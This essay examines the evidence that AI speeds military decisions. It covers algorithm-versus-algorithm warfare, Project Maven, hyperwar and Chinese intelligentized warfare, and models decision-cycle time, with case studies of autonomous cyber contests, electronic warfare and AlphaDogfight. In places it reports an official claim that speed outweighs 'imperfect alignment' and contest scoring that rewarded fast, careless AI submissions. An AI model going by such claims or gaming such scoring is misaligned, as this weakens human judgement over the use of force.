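# Algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare and AI-enabled mission command: the promise and the evidence on decision speed

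## Origins of the idea and the terms it uses

In algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare, each side's software senses, decides or acts against the other side's software, at least partly faster than people can intervene. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan raised the idea with reporters on 30 August 2019, when he was director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), founded in 2018 to bring commercial AI into military use. In his opening statement, reproduced in JAIC's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019), he anticipated warfare "comprising algorithm against algorithm and widespread use of autonomous systems".

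In the same statement, Shanahan named the center's biggest project for the coming fiscal year, "AI for maneuver and fires" ("fires" means artillery, missiles and other weapons that strike at a distance). One part of it was operations-intelligence fusion, which means putting current information about the enemy and about a force's own operations into one shared system. Shanahan also listed command and control across all the services, shorter times from sensor to shooter, target development, the workflows of operations centers, and autonomous and swarming systems. Most of this is headquarters work, and only the last item concerns machines that might do the fighting themselves.

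He gave the reasoning behind it that November, at a conference of the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised the US government. A future fight, as VentureBeat quoted him, may play out "in microseconds at times", and people who face machines without machines of their own run "an unacceptably high risk of losing". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Parts of a future fight will move faster than people can decide.
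2. The opponent will have machines and algorithms that act at that pace.
3. A force that sends people alone against them will probably lose.
4. So the force needs algorithms of its own, and the fight becomes algorithm against algorithm.

Shanahan's reasoning is coherent, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Two computers contesting a network can trade moves in microseconds, but a staff planning a river crossing cannot work that fast, and neither can the enemy staff across the river. The words "at times" are therefore an important qualification. The argument also depends on an assumption Shanahan left out of it, that a force's own algorithms will work well enough under attack to be worth having. He knew this, since he asked for rigorous testing before use so that a system would not "take on a life of its own". The conclusion also leaves open how much people should hand over to algorithms,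 because even a force whose software only advises its officers has them.

Shanahan (2019) was even more modest in his written version of the August statement. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he compared AI to electricity rather than to a weapon, warned against hype, and said its main value was in "better and faster decisions", which might sometimes bring only a brief advantage.

### Command, loops and chains

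Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over forces by deciding, giving orders and monitoring what follows. Mission command is a form of C2 in which the superior states the intent and subordinates decide how to achieve it. For example, a colonel might order a captain to hold a bridge until noon so that the brigade can cross. Because the captain knows the purpose of the order, they can move without asking if the enemy turns up at a ford instead. AI-enabled mission command keeps this arrangement and adds software that gathers information, proposes options and passes orders. A course of action (COA) is a worked-out option for what a force could do. Staffs normally take time to prepare several COAs for a commander to choose from.

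Nearly everyone who writes about speed in war borrows from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. His OODA loop describes decision as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting against an opponent. A pilot sees another aircraft, uses training and experience to work out what it is doing, picks a maneuver, flies it, and then observes the result. The other pilot is doing the same, and whoever completes the loop sooner leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. Husain, in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, adds that each phase contains smaller loops, so a whole war becomes a huge set of perceptions, decisions and actions running in parallel, which he thinks machines handle well. Johnson, in *Automating the OODA Loop*, argues that AI cannot reliably support people in making sense of a strategic situation, let alone replace them.

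The kill chain is a simpler concept that covers the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. It does not account for a thinking opponent, so it is easier to time. In an invented example, an analyst takes 20 minutes to find an enemy gun battery in drone video, the report waits 30 minutes in a queue, the commander takes 5 minutes to consider it, and the strike takes another 5. The cycle time, measured from first observation to completed action and including every wait, is an hour. Software that finds the battery in one minute makes that step 20 times faster but shortens the cycle by less than a third, to 41 minutes.

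Throughput is a separate measure, the number of targets or decisions handled in a given period. The analyst who found three batteries an hour can now find sixty, but a commander who spends five minutes on each can handle only twelve an hour, so the queue grows. If the commander spends one minute on each, the queue stops growing and throughput rises fivefold. None of these timings measures whether the strikes still hit the right targets.

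The distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons also matters for law and policy. A decision-support system informs or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This distinction is clear in principle, but it identifies only who takes the last step. Watson observes in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that software increasingly determines which information officers see, which targets come first and which courses of action look feasible before anyone exercises judgement. The rules also do not require a person at every step. A 2012 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgement", and Heather Roff, the primary author of a set of AI ethics recommendations for the department, told VentureBeat it was a misconception that every military AI system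 must have a human in the loop.

### From drone video to hyperwar

Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, on 26 April 2017. Shanahan ran it before he moved to the Joint AI Center. In the founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told the team to turn the department's enormous volume of data into usable intelligence "at speed". Its first task was limited to drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, which analysts had too little time to watch in full. The team was to supply computer vision that would detect objects, classify them and raise an alert, then fit it into existing programs in 90-day sprints.

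The team started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its tools soon reached users in that campaign. The Department of Defense said the team's immediate focus was on 38 classes of object, to help a workforce facing millions of hours of footage. Google supplied some of the computer vision, but after thousands of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, the company promised to let its contract lapse.

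"Algorithmic warfare" was first the name for a labor-saving tool for intelligence analysts, used against an opponent with nothing comparable. The memorandum does not mention an enemy algorithm. The tool's descendant, the Maven Smart System, is still a decision-support system. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) describes it as a platform for fusing sensor data and detecting objects in real time.

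The more dramatic version came from outside the department. In 2018 Layton, an Australian air force reservist and strategy scholar, distinguished two schools of thought. One wanted to improve existing battle networks (the linked sensors, headquarters and weapons of a modern force) by adding intelligent machines. The other expected the networks to become something different, with swarms of machines at their edge fighting at machine speed.

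Work belongs mostly to the first school. In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"*, he said that networks combining people and machines would make those without AI obsolete, and Axios likened the machine's role to that of an aide-de-camp rather than a general. He also cited a Pentagon war game in which less experienced officers with AI outperformed veterans without it.

The second school's manifesto is "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article by John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who runs the AI company SparkCognition. They redefined an older word, "hyperwar". The American Security Project quotes their definition of it as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that the cycle shrinks to a near-instant response. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), Husain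 said AI would "shrink the OODA cycle to nothingness" while commanders continued to supply intent. This is mission command with machines in place of subordinates, though he did not use that term. He also warned in the interview that too little human control, too soon, would put transparency and safety at risk.

A year later the two men modified their position somewhat. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, they wrote that autonomous weapons alone do not define hyperwar. They said its speed comes in almost equal parts from AI analysis of intelligence and AI decision support in command, and that a person may still be involved in the decision. This is a much weaker and far more plausible claim than their earlier one that human decisions would be almost absent.

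Husain's later article gives the most concrete account of how such a system might work. Planners already use calculators that compare the strength of two forces. He suggests dividing the battlefield into cells of space and time and using sensors to identify what is in each one. Software would then compute the balance of strength in each cell and search for the plan in which the smallest force does the most damage with the fewest losses. No commander could process thousands of such figures as they change, but the scheme depends on the sensors identifying what is in each cell correctly, and an enemy has every reason to deceive them.

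Three of the idea's best-known American advocates had ties to SparkCognition, a company selling AI. Husain founded it, Allen sat on its board, and Work joined the advisory board of its government arm. These ties do not make their arguments wrong.

### Intelligentized warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes present-day war as "informatized", meaning that it depends on information technology, and expects it to become "intelligentized", with AI just as central. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, traced the PLA's early thinking and found that the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, over the champion Lee Sedol had shaped it more than any war. The PLA held high-level seminars on the result, and one commentary likened the board to the battlefield, though the comparison is limited because both Go players can see the whole board. Lieutenant General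 Liu Guozhi, who headed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, drew a lesson about competition: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" CNAS (2017) noted that some PLA thinkers anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which human cognition can no longer keep up with the tempo of combat.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) found less agreement in a wider sample. For *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, they read 52 articles published from October 2017 to December 2020 in outlets tied to the Communist Party, the government or the army. Some of the writers expected war to become a contest between algorithms, and the articles argued that AI would speed up the entire OODA loop. Most still kept people in command, especially at the strategic level, but allowed machines more freedom in tactical fighting. Many drew on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that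 people decide wars. A minority thought the speed and complexity of future combat would eventually lead machines to replace people altogether. The articles also listed weaknesses that Husain's scheme omits. Superfluous or corrupted data can defeat AI systems, which also respond badly to situations outside a set range. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet reached an official understanding of intelligent warfare.

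The debate has continued since. Kania (2021) still described intelligentized warfare as a future form that Chinese leaders believed was coming, and in January 2025 the army's newspaper published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* in a long-running column on the subject. The article is about AI with general rather than specialized abilities.

The American and Chinese militaries did not reach their similar views independently. Kania found PLA researchers closely following the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, an effort to regain a technological lead through AI and robotics, and CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* notes that Chinese theorists write of "algorithmic warfare" much as Work did. The American side may also have borrowed from the Chinese. In August 2019, Shanahan placed algorithm-against-algorithm fighting in a future of "informatized warfare",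 the PLA's term for the stage before the one he was describing.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Speed is now central to American policy. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, built the strategy around seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, is to find ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled forces, so official policy now includes the enemy algorithm that was missing in 2017. A third, Ender's Foundry, is to speed up simulation so that the US stays ahead of opponents who also have AI.

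Much of the text under the memorandum's heading "Speed Wins" concerns how fast the department adopts software, not how fast a commander decides. Newly released commercial models are to reach users within 30 days, and a board that meets monthly may waive requirements that are not in statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth also said "speed wins; speed dominates" while explaining how a new team would measure the pace of deployment. The memorandum does ask for "operational cycle-time metrics" on every project. Those could become useful evidence if the department defines them to include the waits between steps and publishes them.

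Unlike Shanahan's speeches, the strategy also tells leaders that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its users intend. It gives no evidence for this claim, and its unclassified text does not mention human judgement over the use of force. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano interpret the wider push as a change in who holds authority to decide. The Department of the Air Force's later *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites the memorandum as one of the authorities under which it was written.

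### The claims at issue

The case for algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare and AI-enabled mission command rests on separate claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Proponents say that AI makes decisions faster. That matters in a fight only if the whole decision cycle gets shorter, and searching drone video more quickly may leave the later steps as slow as before.

Their claim that faster decisions win holds only if the decisions are good enough and the force can carry them out before the situation changes again. Shanahan usually wrote "better and faster" as though the two came together.

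They also say that human judgement will survive, with commanders supplying the intent, weighing what the software proposes and overruling it when it is wrong. Two well-known habits work against this. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Time pressure is a further difficulty. Alongside Work's case for AI, Axios raised the concern that if war runs at machine speed, it is not clear how free a commander will be to reject the machines' recommendations.

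## What a faster decision is worth

Testing whether speed wins requires knowing how long the whole decision cycle takes, how long the opportunity lasts, and how often quick decisions are right. It also requires the same figures for the enemy, because speed is an advantage only over a slower opponent.

### Adding up the cycle

*Analysis of OODA Loop based on Adversarial for Complex Game Environments* (2022) writes the time for one OODA loop as the sum of its four step times. A strike or a maneuver needs a finer division:

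cycle time = sensing + transmission + analysis + planning + approval + movement of forces + assessment

*Compressing the Kill Chain*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the US Air Force's list of steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Transmission and approval also take time but are not listed separately, so each wait counts toward the step it delays.

RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* describes a scheme for hitting mobile targets that shows how many steps an attack can take. Recognition software screens radar images, and controllers in an airborne command post check the ones that remain. A combat aircraft then drops a small drone, which circles the target and sends back pictures. The controllers and the aircrew weigh the risks before a controller authorizes the attack. Better software shortens the screening, but the drone still has to fly to the target.

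The figures in this table are illustrative. The 19 minutes for planning matches a time from a real experiment, and the rest are invented.

| Step | Before (minutes) | After (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 6 | 6 |
| Transmission | 3 | 3 |
| Analysis | 8 | 8 |
| Planning | 19 | 1 |
| Approval | 7 | 7 |
| Movement of forces | 14 | 14 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 |
| Whole cycle | 60 | 42 |

Planning is now 19 times faster, but the cycle is only 1.43 times faster. The general rule is simple. If a share p of the cycle becomes k times faster, that share shrinks to p/k, while the remaining 1 − p takes as long as before. The whole cycle therefore speeds up by a factor of

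1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In the example, p is 19/60 and k is 19, which gives a speedup of 1/0.70, or 1.43. A planner that took no time would still leave 41 minutes, a speedup of 1.46. Halving the movement time would save another seven minutes, but that requires faster vehicles or closer positions.

The formula is also useful for checking other people's promises. Writing for the Modern War Institute, John Brennan and Adarsh Kulkarni of the AI company Scale AI imagined a night battle between two armies that wrecks several battalions. They wanted a new battalion, assembled from what was left, to be ready to fight in one hour instead of eight. That eightfold gain is possible only if at least seven of the eight hours are spent on work that software can speed up. Software might speed up the transfer of personnel, medical and supply records, but not driving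 to the assembly point or handing out ammunition. The battle is imagined, so there is no breakdown of the eight hours to check the figures against.

Speeding up one step can also move the delay to another, as the American military found with network-centric warfare. Arthur Cebrowski of the US Navy proposed the idea in 1998, expecting that networks would let forces share information and decide faster. Hudson Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Future Warfare* describes how, during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, command centers in Kuwait and Qatar collected far more reports from satellites, aircraft, radars and field units than they could process, so information arrived sooner but then waited for analysis.

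AI is now the proposed remedy for that wait, and some writers have already turned to the time commanders take to decide. War Room (2026), an Army War College publication, describes a future stage in which the deliberate "decide" step becomes the bottleneck and prediction leads directly to action. This would save time by leaving out the decision.

### A target that moves away

A faster decision helps only if something would have been lost during the delay. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher is equally likely to drive off in any given minute, however long it has already been there. The chance that it is still in place after a time T is then exp(−T/τ), where τ is its average stay. If τ is 60 minutes, a force with a 60-minute cycle finds the launcher still there 37% of the time. Improving a single step to shorten the cycle to 42 minutes raises that to 50%, so the force catches about a third more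 launchers.

Suppose the faster method is also wrong more often. The chance of success is the chance that the decision is right multiplied by the chance that the target is still there. If the chance of being right falls by about 26% of its original value, the whole gain from speed is cancelled, because 1 − exp(−18/60) is 0.26. For example, a staff that was right nine times in ten with the slower method breaks even if it is right two times in three with the faster one.

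That margin assumes that a wrong strike does no harm. If a wrong strike does as much harm as a right one does good, whether or not the real target has left, the faster staff must be right at least 82% of the time. A fall in quality of about 9% would then cancel the gain.

The value of the same 18 minutes also depends heavily on how long the target stays. Leaving the harm from wrong strikes aside again, the figures are:

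| Average stay | Still there after 60 minutes | Still there after 42 minutes | Fall in quality that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2% | 1.5% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 37% | 50% | 26% |
| 10 hours | 90% | 93% | 3% |

Both staffs miss most targets that stay ten minutes and catch most that stay ten hours. The faster staff catches the most extra targets when the average stay is about 50 minutes, so the one-hour example is close to its best case.

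Some real targets fall well outside that range. *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets* (Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren, 2007) noted that individual terrorists may expose themselves for only a few minutes. Catching them depends on having the right sensors in the right places or redirecting sensors quickly. A faster planner does not help if no sensor is watching. Marzolf's *Time Critical Targeting* found that in the 1991 Gulf War and over Serbia, the US Air Force often could not strike an emerging target before it went back into hiding. His answer included a "preemptive kill chain", which relies on predicting where a target will be rather than reacting to it sooner.

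The quality lost by deciding faster has to be measured in each case, and it differed widely between two recent tests of non-military software. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) used a game to compare a capable "teacher" program with a faster program trained to imitate it. The teacher hit with 95.5% of its shots when it acted without delay and with 86.8% when it had the same delay as its imitator. The imitator hit with 80.0%. Delay therefore reduced the hit rate by 8.7 percentage points, and the imitator's poorer decisions reduced it by another 6.8, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 12.4.

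*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tested language models on text that kept changing and scored their decisions on both accuracy and timing. Without a reasoning step, the model Terra answered 0.77 seconds faster than it did with one, stayed accurate and scored higher, while Luna answered 1.13 seconds faster but lost 46.4 points of accuracy and scored lower. Jev beat three slower models by 6.4 to 13.0 points, even though its untimed accuracy was 27.5 to 37.5 points lower.

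Jev's result is good evidence that a fast, mediocre decision can beat a slow, accurate one. However, the only harm from a wrong answer in this benchmark is the time lost until a better one replaces it, whereas a mistaken artillery strike can do lasting harm.

### The enemy's clock

Real crews adapt to being hunted, which the example so far has left out. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that Serb tank crews hid under trees and Taliban fighters hid in caves after precision weapons made anything in the open vulnerable. If the launcher's crew learns about the shorter cycle and cuts its average stay from 60 minutes to 42, the chance of catching it falls back to 37%. Mesic and Hamilton (2004) treated attacks of this kind as a two-player game because the success of such attacks often depends on what the enemy decides to do.

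When two forces hunt each other, the advantage of speed also depends on how fast the opponent is. Suppose two gun batteries each take an average of 60 minutes to find and hit the other, with times that vary at random in the same way as the launcher's stay. Each has an even chance of hitting first. If one battery cuts its average to 42 minutes, its chance rises to 59%. If the other does the same, the chances are even again, but both now have, on average, 18 fewer minutes in which someone might notice a mistake.

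The first battery could also have reached 59% without speeding up, by using decoys and jamming to raise the enemy's average to 86 minutes. Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefings from 1987 that Air University Press published in 2018, advises a force to both shorten its own time and lengthen its adversary's. The aim is a "favorable mismatch", and absolute speed matters only as a way to produce one.

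Mathematical models of rival headquarters also show that a shorter decision cycle need not put a force ahead, though these are models rather than observations of war. *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (2020) represents decision cycles as linked oscillators, like pendulums that pull on one another. It finds that the Blue side gets ahead of Red's decision process only in some regions of the model's behavior. *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling* (2023) adds combat and maneuver to a model of this type, in which the capacity for rapid decisions interacts with how units are connected and how strongly they influence one another.

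But a faster decision can also be a better one. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, describe the "Tizzy angle", a simple rule that British controllers used in the Second World War to plot a fighter's course toward a bomber. The rule saved several minutes, and it raised the interception rate to about 90% when the controllers knew the bomber's altitude. Grossman and Goldman list "faster" as only one way to gain an analytical advantage, alongside "novel" and "better", and they also recommend attacking the enemy's analysis.

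### Waiting and supplies

Waiting is sometimes better than acting at once. Suppose a commander is 60% sure that a column of vehicles is hostile, and a second drone pass would take 15 minutes and make the identification 90% reliable. If the column stays for an hour on average, there is a 78% chance that it will still be there after the second pass. Waiting then succeeds 70% of the time, against 60% for striking at once, and results in fewer strikes on the wrong people. If the average stay is under about 37 minutes, striking at once succeeds more often, but the commander may still prefer to wait because of the harm a mistaken strike would do.

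Probably the most underrated argument for faster planning is that it leaves time to check the target again. A staff that saves 18 minutes can use some of them for another look and still strike no later than it would have under its old cycle.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* argues that more information improves a decision only up to a point, and then makes it worse. Some deadlines are real. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes aircraft with only minutes of fuel left when an AI system highlights a single building. The fuel sets that deadline, so a tanker or a second pair of aircraft might improve the decision more than a faster algorithm would.

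Tshilidzi Marwala goes further in United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* and recommends "deliberate friction", compulsory checks in areas such as diplomacy, strategic planning and nuclear command. He considers a quick but opaque system far more dangerous than a slightly slower one that people can interpret. The case for such checks is strongest where a mistake is irreversible and a delay of some minutes does little harm, and much weaker for a ship's crew facing an incoming missile.

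In many operations, the pace depends on supplies and transport rather than on how quickly the staff plans. A brigade that receives 24 guided rockets a day can strike 24 targets at one rocket each, whether its staff prepares 30 strikes or 300. A faster staff may choose better targets from the longer list, but the number of strikes stays the same. Movement also limits the gain. If crossing a river takes seven hours, and engineers need most of that time to bring up and assemble a bridge, saving 18 minutes of planning shortens the operation by about 4%.

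Even people who want faster kill chains do not rely on speed alone. Penney (2023), of the airpower think tank the Mitchell Institute, lists speed alongside scale, scope and survivability in the title of a paper on kill chains.

### Boyd's orientation and Johnson's critique

Boyd wanted speed, but he did not expect equipment to supply it. His *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing he was still revising around 1991, begins with American failures such as the evacuation of Saigon. He complained that the institutional response was to buy more sensors, computers, satellites and "fusion centers" and connect them all in one giant system. He thought this missed the human side of command, and he would probably have objected to some current proposals for the same reason.

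Boyd thought orientation was the most important part of the loop. Orientation is the picture of the world that a person forms from heritage, culture, experience and unfolding events, and it shapes what they notice, which choices they consider and how they act. Boyd warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and eventually chaos, but he also thought that harmony without rapidity makes a force rigid and predictable.

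He wanted speed to come from shared experience. Officers who have trained together in many situations form similar pictures of events, trust one another and need fewer explicit messages, which saves time. Modern War Institute's *Shared Understanding at Machine Speed* argues much the same about AI, saying that an advantage also comes from units that can act independently yet coherently.

One of Boyd's examples was Yashayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the June 1967 war. Gavish had radio links, air reconnaissance and a signals staff that monitored his divisions' communications. He also flew from unit to unit by helicopter and listened to subordinate radio networks himself. By his own account, this once allowed him to correct an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a subordinate's headquarters. Faster transmission would have spread that impression sooner without correcting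 it.

*Speed versus Quickness* uses Boyd's ideas to explain how a force with a naturally faster decision loop can lose. The faster side, B, acts fast but in the wrong direction, which helps side A. Events then surprise B, and A controls the pace even though each of its loops takes longer. B may still recover if A fails to press its advantage.

Johnson, a strategic studies lecturer at Aberdeen, builds his case against automating the loop on this emphasis. He acknowledges that critics have called Boyd's concept simplistic, unoriginal and even pseudoscientific, but sides with those who read it as an analogy for how commanders think and adapt. His argument has several steps:

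1. Observation means little without orientation, which depends on experience and on the political and cultural setting.
2. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, while war keeps producing new situations and opponents who change the rules.
3. Software can therefore help with prediction, but it cannot supply the judgement that gives a prediction its meaning.
4. In practice the line between the two blurs, because people under pressure hand over more than they intended.
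5. Tactical decisions have strategic effects, so restricting automation to the tactical level will not contain the consequences.

He calls the pursuit of ever shorter cycles "rapid looping". He cites Boyd's view that the faster rhythm of lower levels must fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones, or the whole force loses coherence.

Johnson is more persuasive about what the popular version of the loop leaves out than about what machines cannot do. He argues from theory and examples, and does not measure whether staffs with AI understand situations worse than staffs without it. People misread wars too, as Gavish's subordinate did. Johnson also accepts that AI can make some standardized work, including satellite navigation and logistics, faster and more accurate. His critique applies best to new situations with little data and high stakes, and much less to sorting a backlog of drone video.

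The best reply from those who think tempo decides battles is that orientation does matter most, and speed is a way to attack the enemy's. Boyd wrote in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* that a force should operate "at a faster tempo or rhythm" than its adversaries. An enemy who faces rapid changes cannot form a picture that matches events and becomes confused. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* adds that uncertainty and doubt reduce both the speed and the quality of an opponent's decisions. On this view, deciding faster may be worth a slightly worse decision if it causes the enemy to make a much worse one.

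The usual evidence for this reply comes from the Korean War. Hudson Institute credits the American F-86 fighter with 3.7 kills for every loss against the MiG-15, which climbed and turned better, and attributes the result largely to faster decisions. It also says the F-86 had better radar and a much clearer view from the cockpit. A pilot with a better view decides sooner but also knows more, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the advantage came from faster decisions and how much from better ones. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* points out that Boyd developed the loop for air combat between similar opponents. By the bottleneck formula, faster decisions help most when seeing and deciding take up a large share of the cycle, and that share is far larger in a dogfight than in a river crossing.

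*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) summarizes Boyd's view that the faster side wins if all else is equal, but it finds Boyd's OODA loop a poor model for a command system because the loop leaves out planning and system delays. Annett expects differences in decision-making capability, including speed, to be decisive as AI spreads.

Deciding faster also lets a force correct itself more often, an advantage that the example of a single strike on a launcher does not capture. Over seven hours, a force that decides every 42 minutes and is right 70% of the time makes, on average, seven good decisions and three bad ones. A force that decides every hour and is right 80% of the time makes 5.6 good decisions and 1.4 bad ones. The faster force comes out ahead if it can undo its mistakes, as a company can turn back from the wrong road, but it may well do worse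 if one of its three bad decisions is a strike on its own troops.

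## How opposing algorithms contend

Opposing programs fight mainly by changing some of each other's input data, so each program's response affects the other's next one. For example, a jammer alters what an enemy radio receives, the radio switches frequency, and the jammer must then respond to the new signal.

Few public tests pit algorithms directly against each other. Many put a machine against a person, which measures how far the machine outperforms people at a task. Beating a person does not show what happens when both sides have such a machine, because the advantage in reaction time then largely cancels out. Other tests have machines race each other on a fixed problem, with no opponent interfering.

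### Cyber attack and defense

In a fight between computer networks, software examines program code, network traffic and crash records to select which flaws to attack and which patches (repairs) to install. Attacking a known flaw can take a fraction of a second, while finding a new one may take hours. People build the systems beforehand, set the permitted targets, and usually approve changes to important computers.

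DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a machine-against-machine contest on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams entered, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, and Communications of the ACM put the budget at $55 million. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Supercomputers Seek and Destroy Software Bugs in DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge* describes the final, in which seven computers competed for eight hours without human help. Each defended its own copies of a set of programs and attacked its rivals' copies. Teams earned points for keeping their programs running, resisting attacks and proving flaws in other teams' copies. Installing a patch briefly took a program out of service.

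A system called Mayhem won the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge (DARPA, 2016). TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap* reports that Mayhem crashed and did nothing for most of the last part of the contest, yet still beat six rivals. Its strong start explains much of the win. The rules probably helped too, since a machine that changed nothing avoided the downtime that came with patches. Mayhem then entered a tournament against teams of human hackers and finished last.

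Machines have since done much better against people. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Palisade Research, 2025) describes a hacking contest open to both, in which the best AI team finished in the top 5%.

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and added large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its targets were real open-source projects, such as the network tool Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines of code, whereas the 2016 machines had worked on simplified programs written for a special operating system. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the teams' code, the organizers' database and discussions with every finalist. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The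 scored projects contained 63 planted flaws, most of them written by hand so that they could not have been in the models' training data. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, gives limits of 6 and 12 hours for the tasks. DARPA announced that the seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43.

The scoring rules rewarded speed. A patch earned six points if a team submitted it at once and three at the last minute, while proof that a flaw existed earned between one and two, less than even a late patch. The penalty for inaccuracy was much lighter, as a system with half its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its points on that task. A fast, careless system could therefore easily outscore a slow, careful one, though it could lose up to seven points for linking findings to the wrong flaw. The penalty would be far greater for an army that struck the wrong target half the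 time.

The power of the AI models did not determine the ranking either. Team Atlanta won by combining many independent methods of finding and repairing flaws, and Trail of Bits came second while deliberately avoiding the most powerful reasoning models.

The organizers tested each patch against the attacks found by every team, so the finalists never attacked one another directly. The contest is good evidence that machines can find and repair flaws within hours, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform against an enemy that studies the repair and changes its attack.

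### Electronic warfare

Electronic warfare is the contest over radio signals, including radar, communications and satellite navigation. Software in a jammer measures a signal's frequency, strength and timing, estimates what equipment produced it, and picks a way to drown out or imitate the signal. The other side's software detects the interference and changes the signal.

A standard US Army radio changes frequency about 111 times a second, or once every nine milliseconds. A jammer that tries to follow it has less than nine milliseconds to find each new frequency and respond, while a person needs about 200 milliseconds to react. People therefore work before and after the exchange. Beforehand, they decide which signals to attack or leave alone and compile libraries of known enemy signals. Afterward, analysts study recordings of unfamiliar signals and update the libraries. In 2012 DARPA began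 the Adaptive Radar Countermeasures program, which aimed to let software on an aircraft work out a response to an unknown radar during the flight, without waiting for a library update.

Speed matters a great deal in this contest, but a slower jammer with enough power can cover the whole band at once, and then it makes no difference how quickly the radio changes frequency. This takes a lot of power, and the strong signal gives away the jammer's position. Militaries keep most results secret, so there is no public record of how often adaptive software beats brute-force jamming.

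Algorithms also depend on sensor data, and one that picks targets in a second is of little use if the data never arrive. Jamming a single radio is a small part of this contest. Atlantic Council's *Information Fires* (2026) calls for changes to US training, doctrine and organization so that forces can quickly deploy ways to counter an opponent's command, sensing and targeting systems as a whole.

### Air combat

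In a dogfight, software takes in the position, speed and heading of both aircraft and decides many times a second how to maneuver and when to fire. DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials of 2019 and 2020 tested such software in simulated F-16s. Eight companies had less than a year to build AI agents (programs that choose their own actions). In the opening round, the agents faced five adversary algorithms, according to Host's *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the agents struggled at that stage simply to fly the aircraft.

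DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Heron Systems' agent, Falco, beat the seven other agents and then won 5–0 against an F-16 pilot with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco had learned from at least four billion training examples.

The matches between agents are better evidence about algorithm-versus-algorithm warfare than the human pilot's defeat, which received most of the attention. All eight agents reacted at machine speed, so reaction time cannot explain why Falco came first. It probably won through better training and aggressive tactics. Falco often fired head-on as the two aircraft flew toward each other. It could do this without danger because the matches were simulated, but Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, notes that pilots may not take this shot in training because of the risk of collision.

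The simulator also removed much of the difficulty. It gave Falco the exact position of the other aircraft, which a real fighter has to find with its sensors. Fortune (2020) describes the weapon as essentially a laser beam that stood in for a gun. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the program, said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers".

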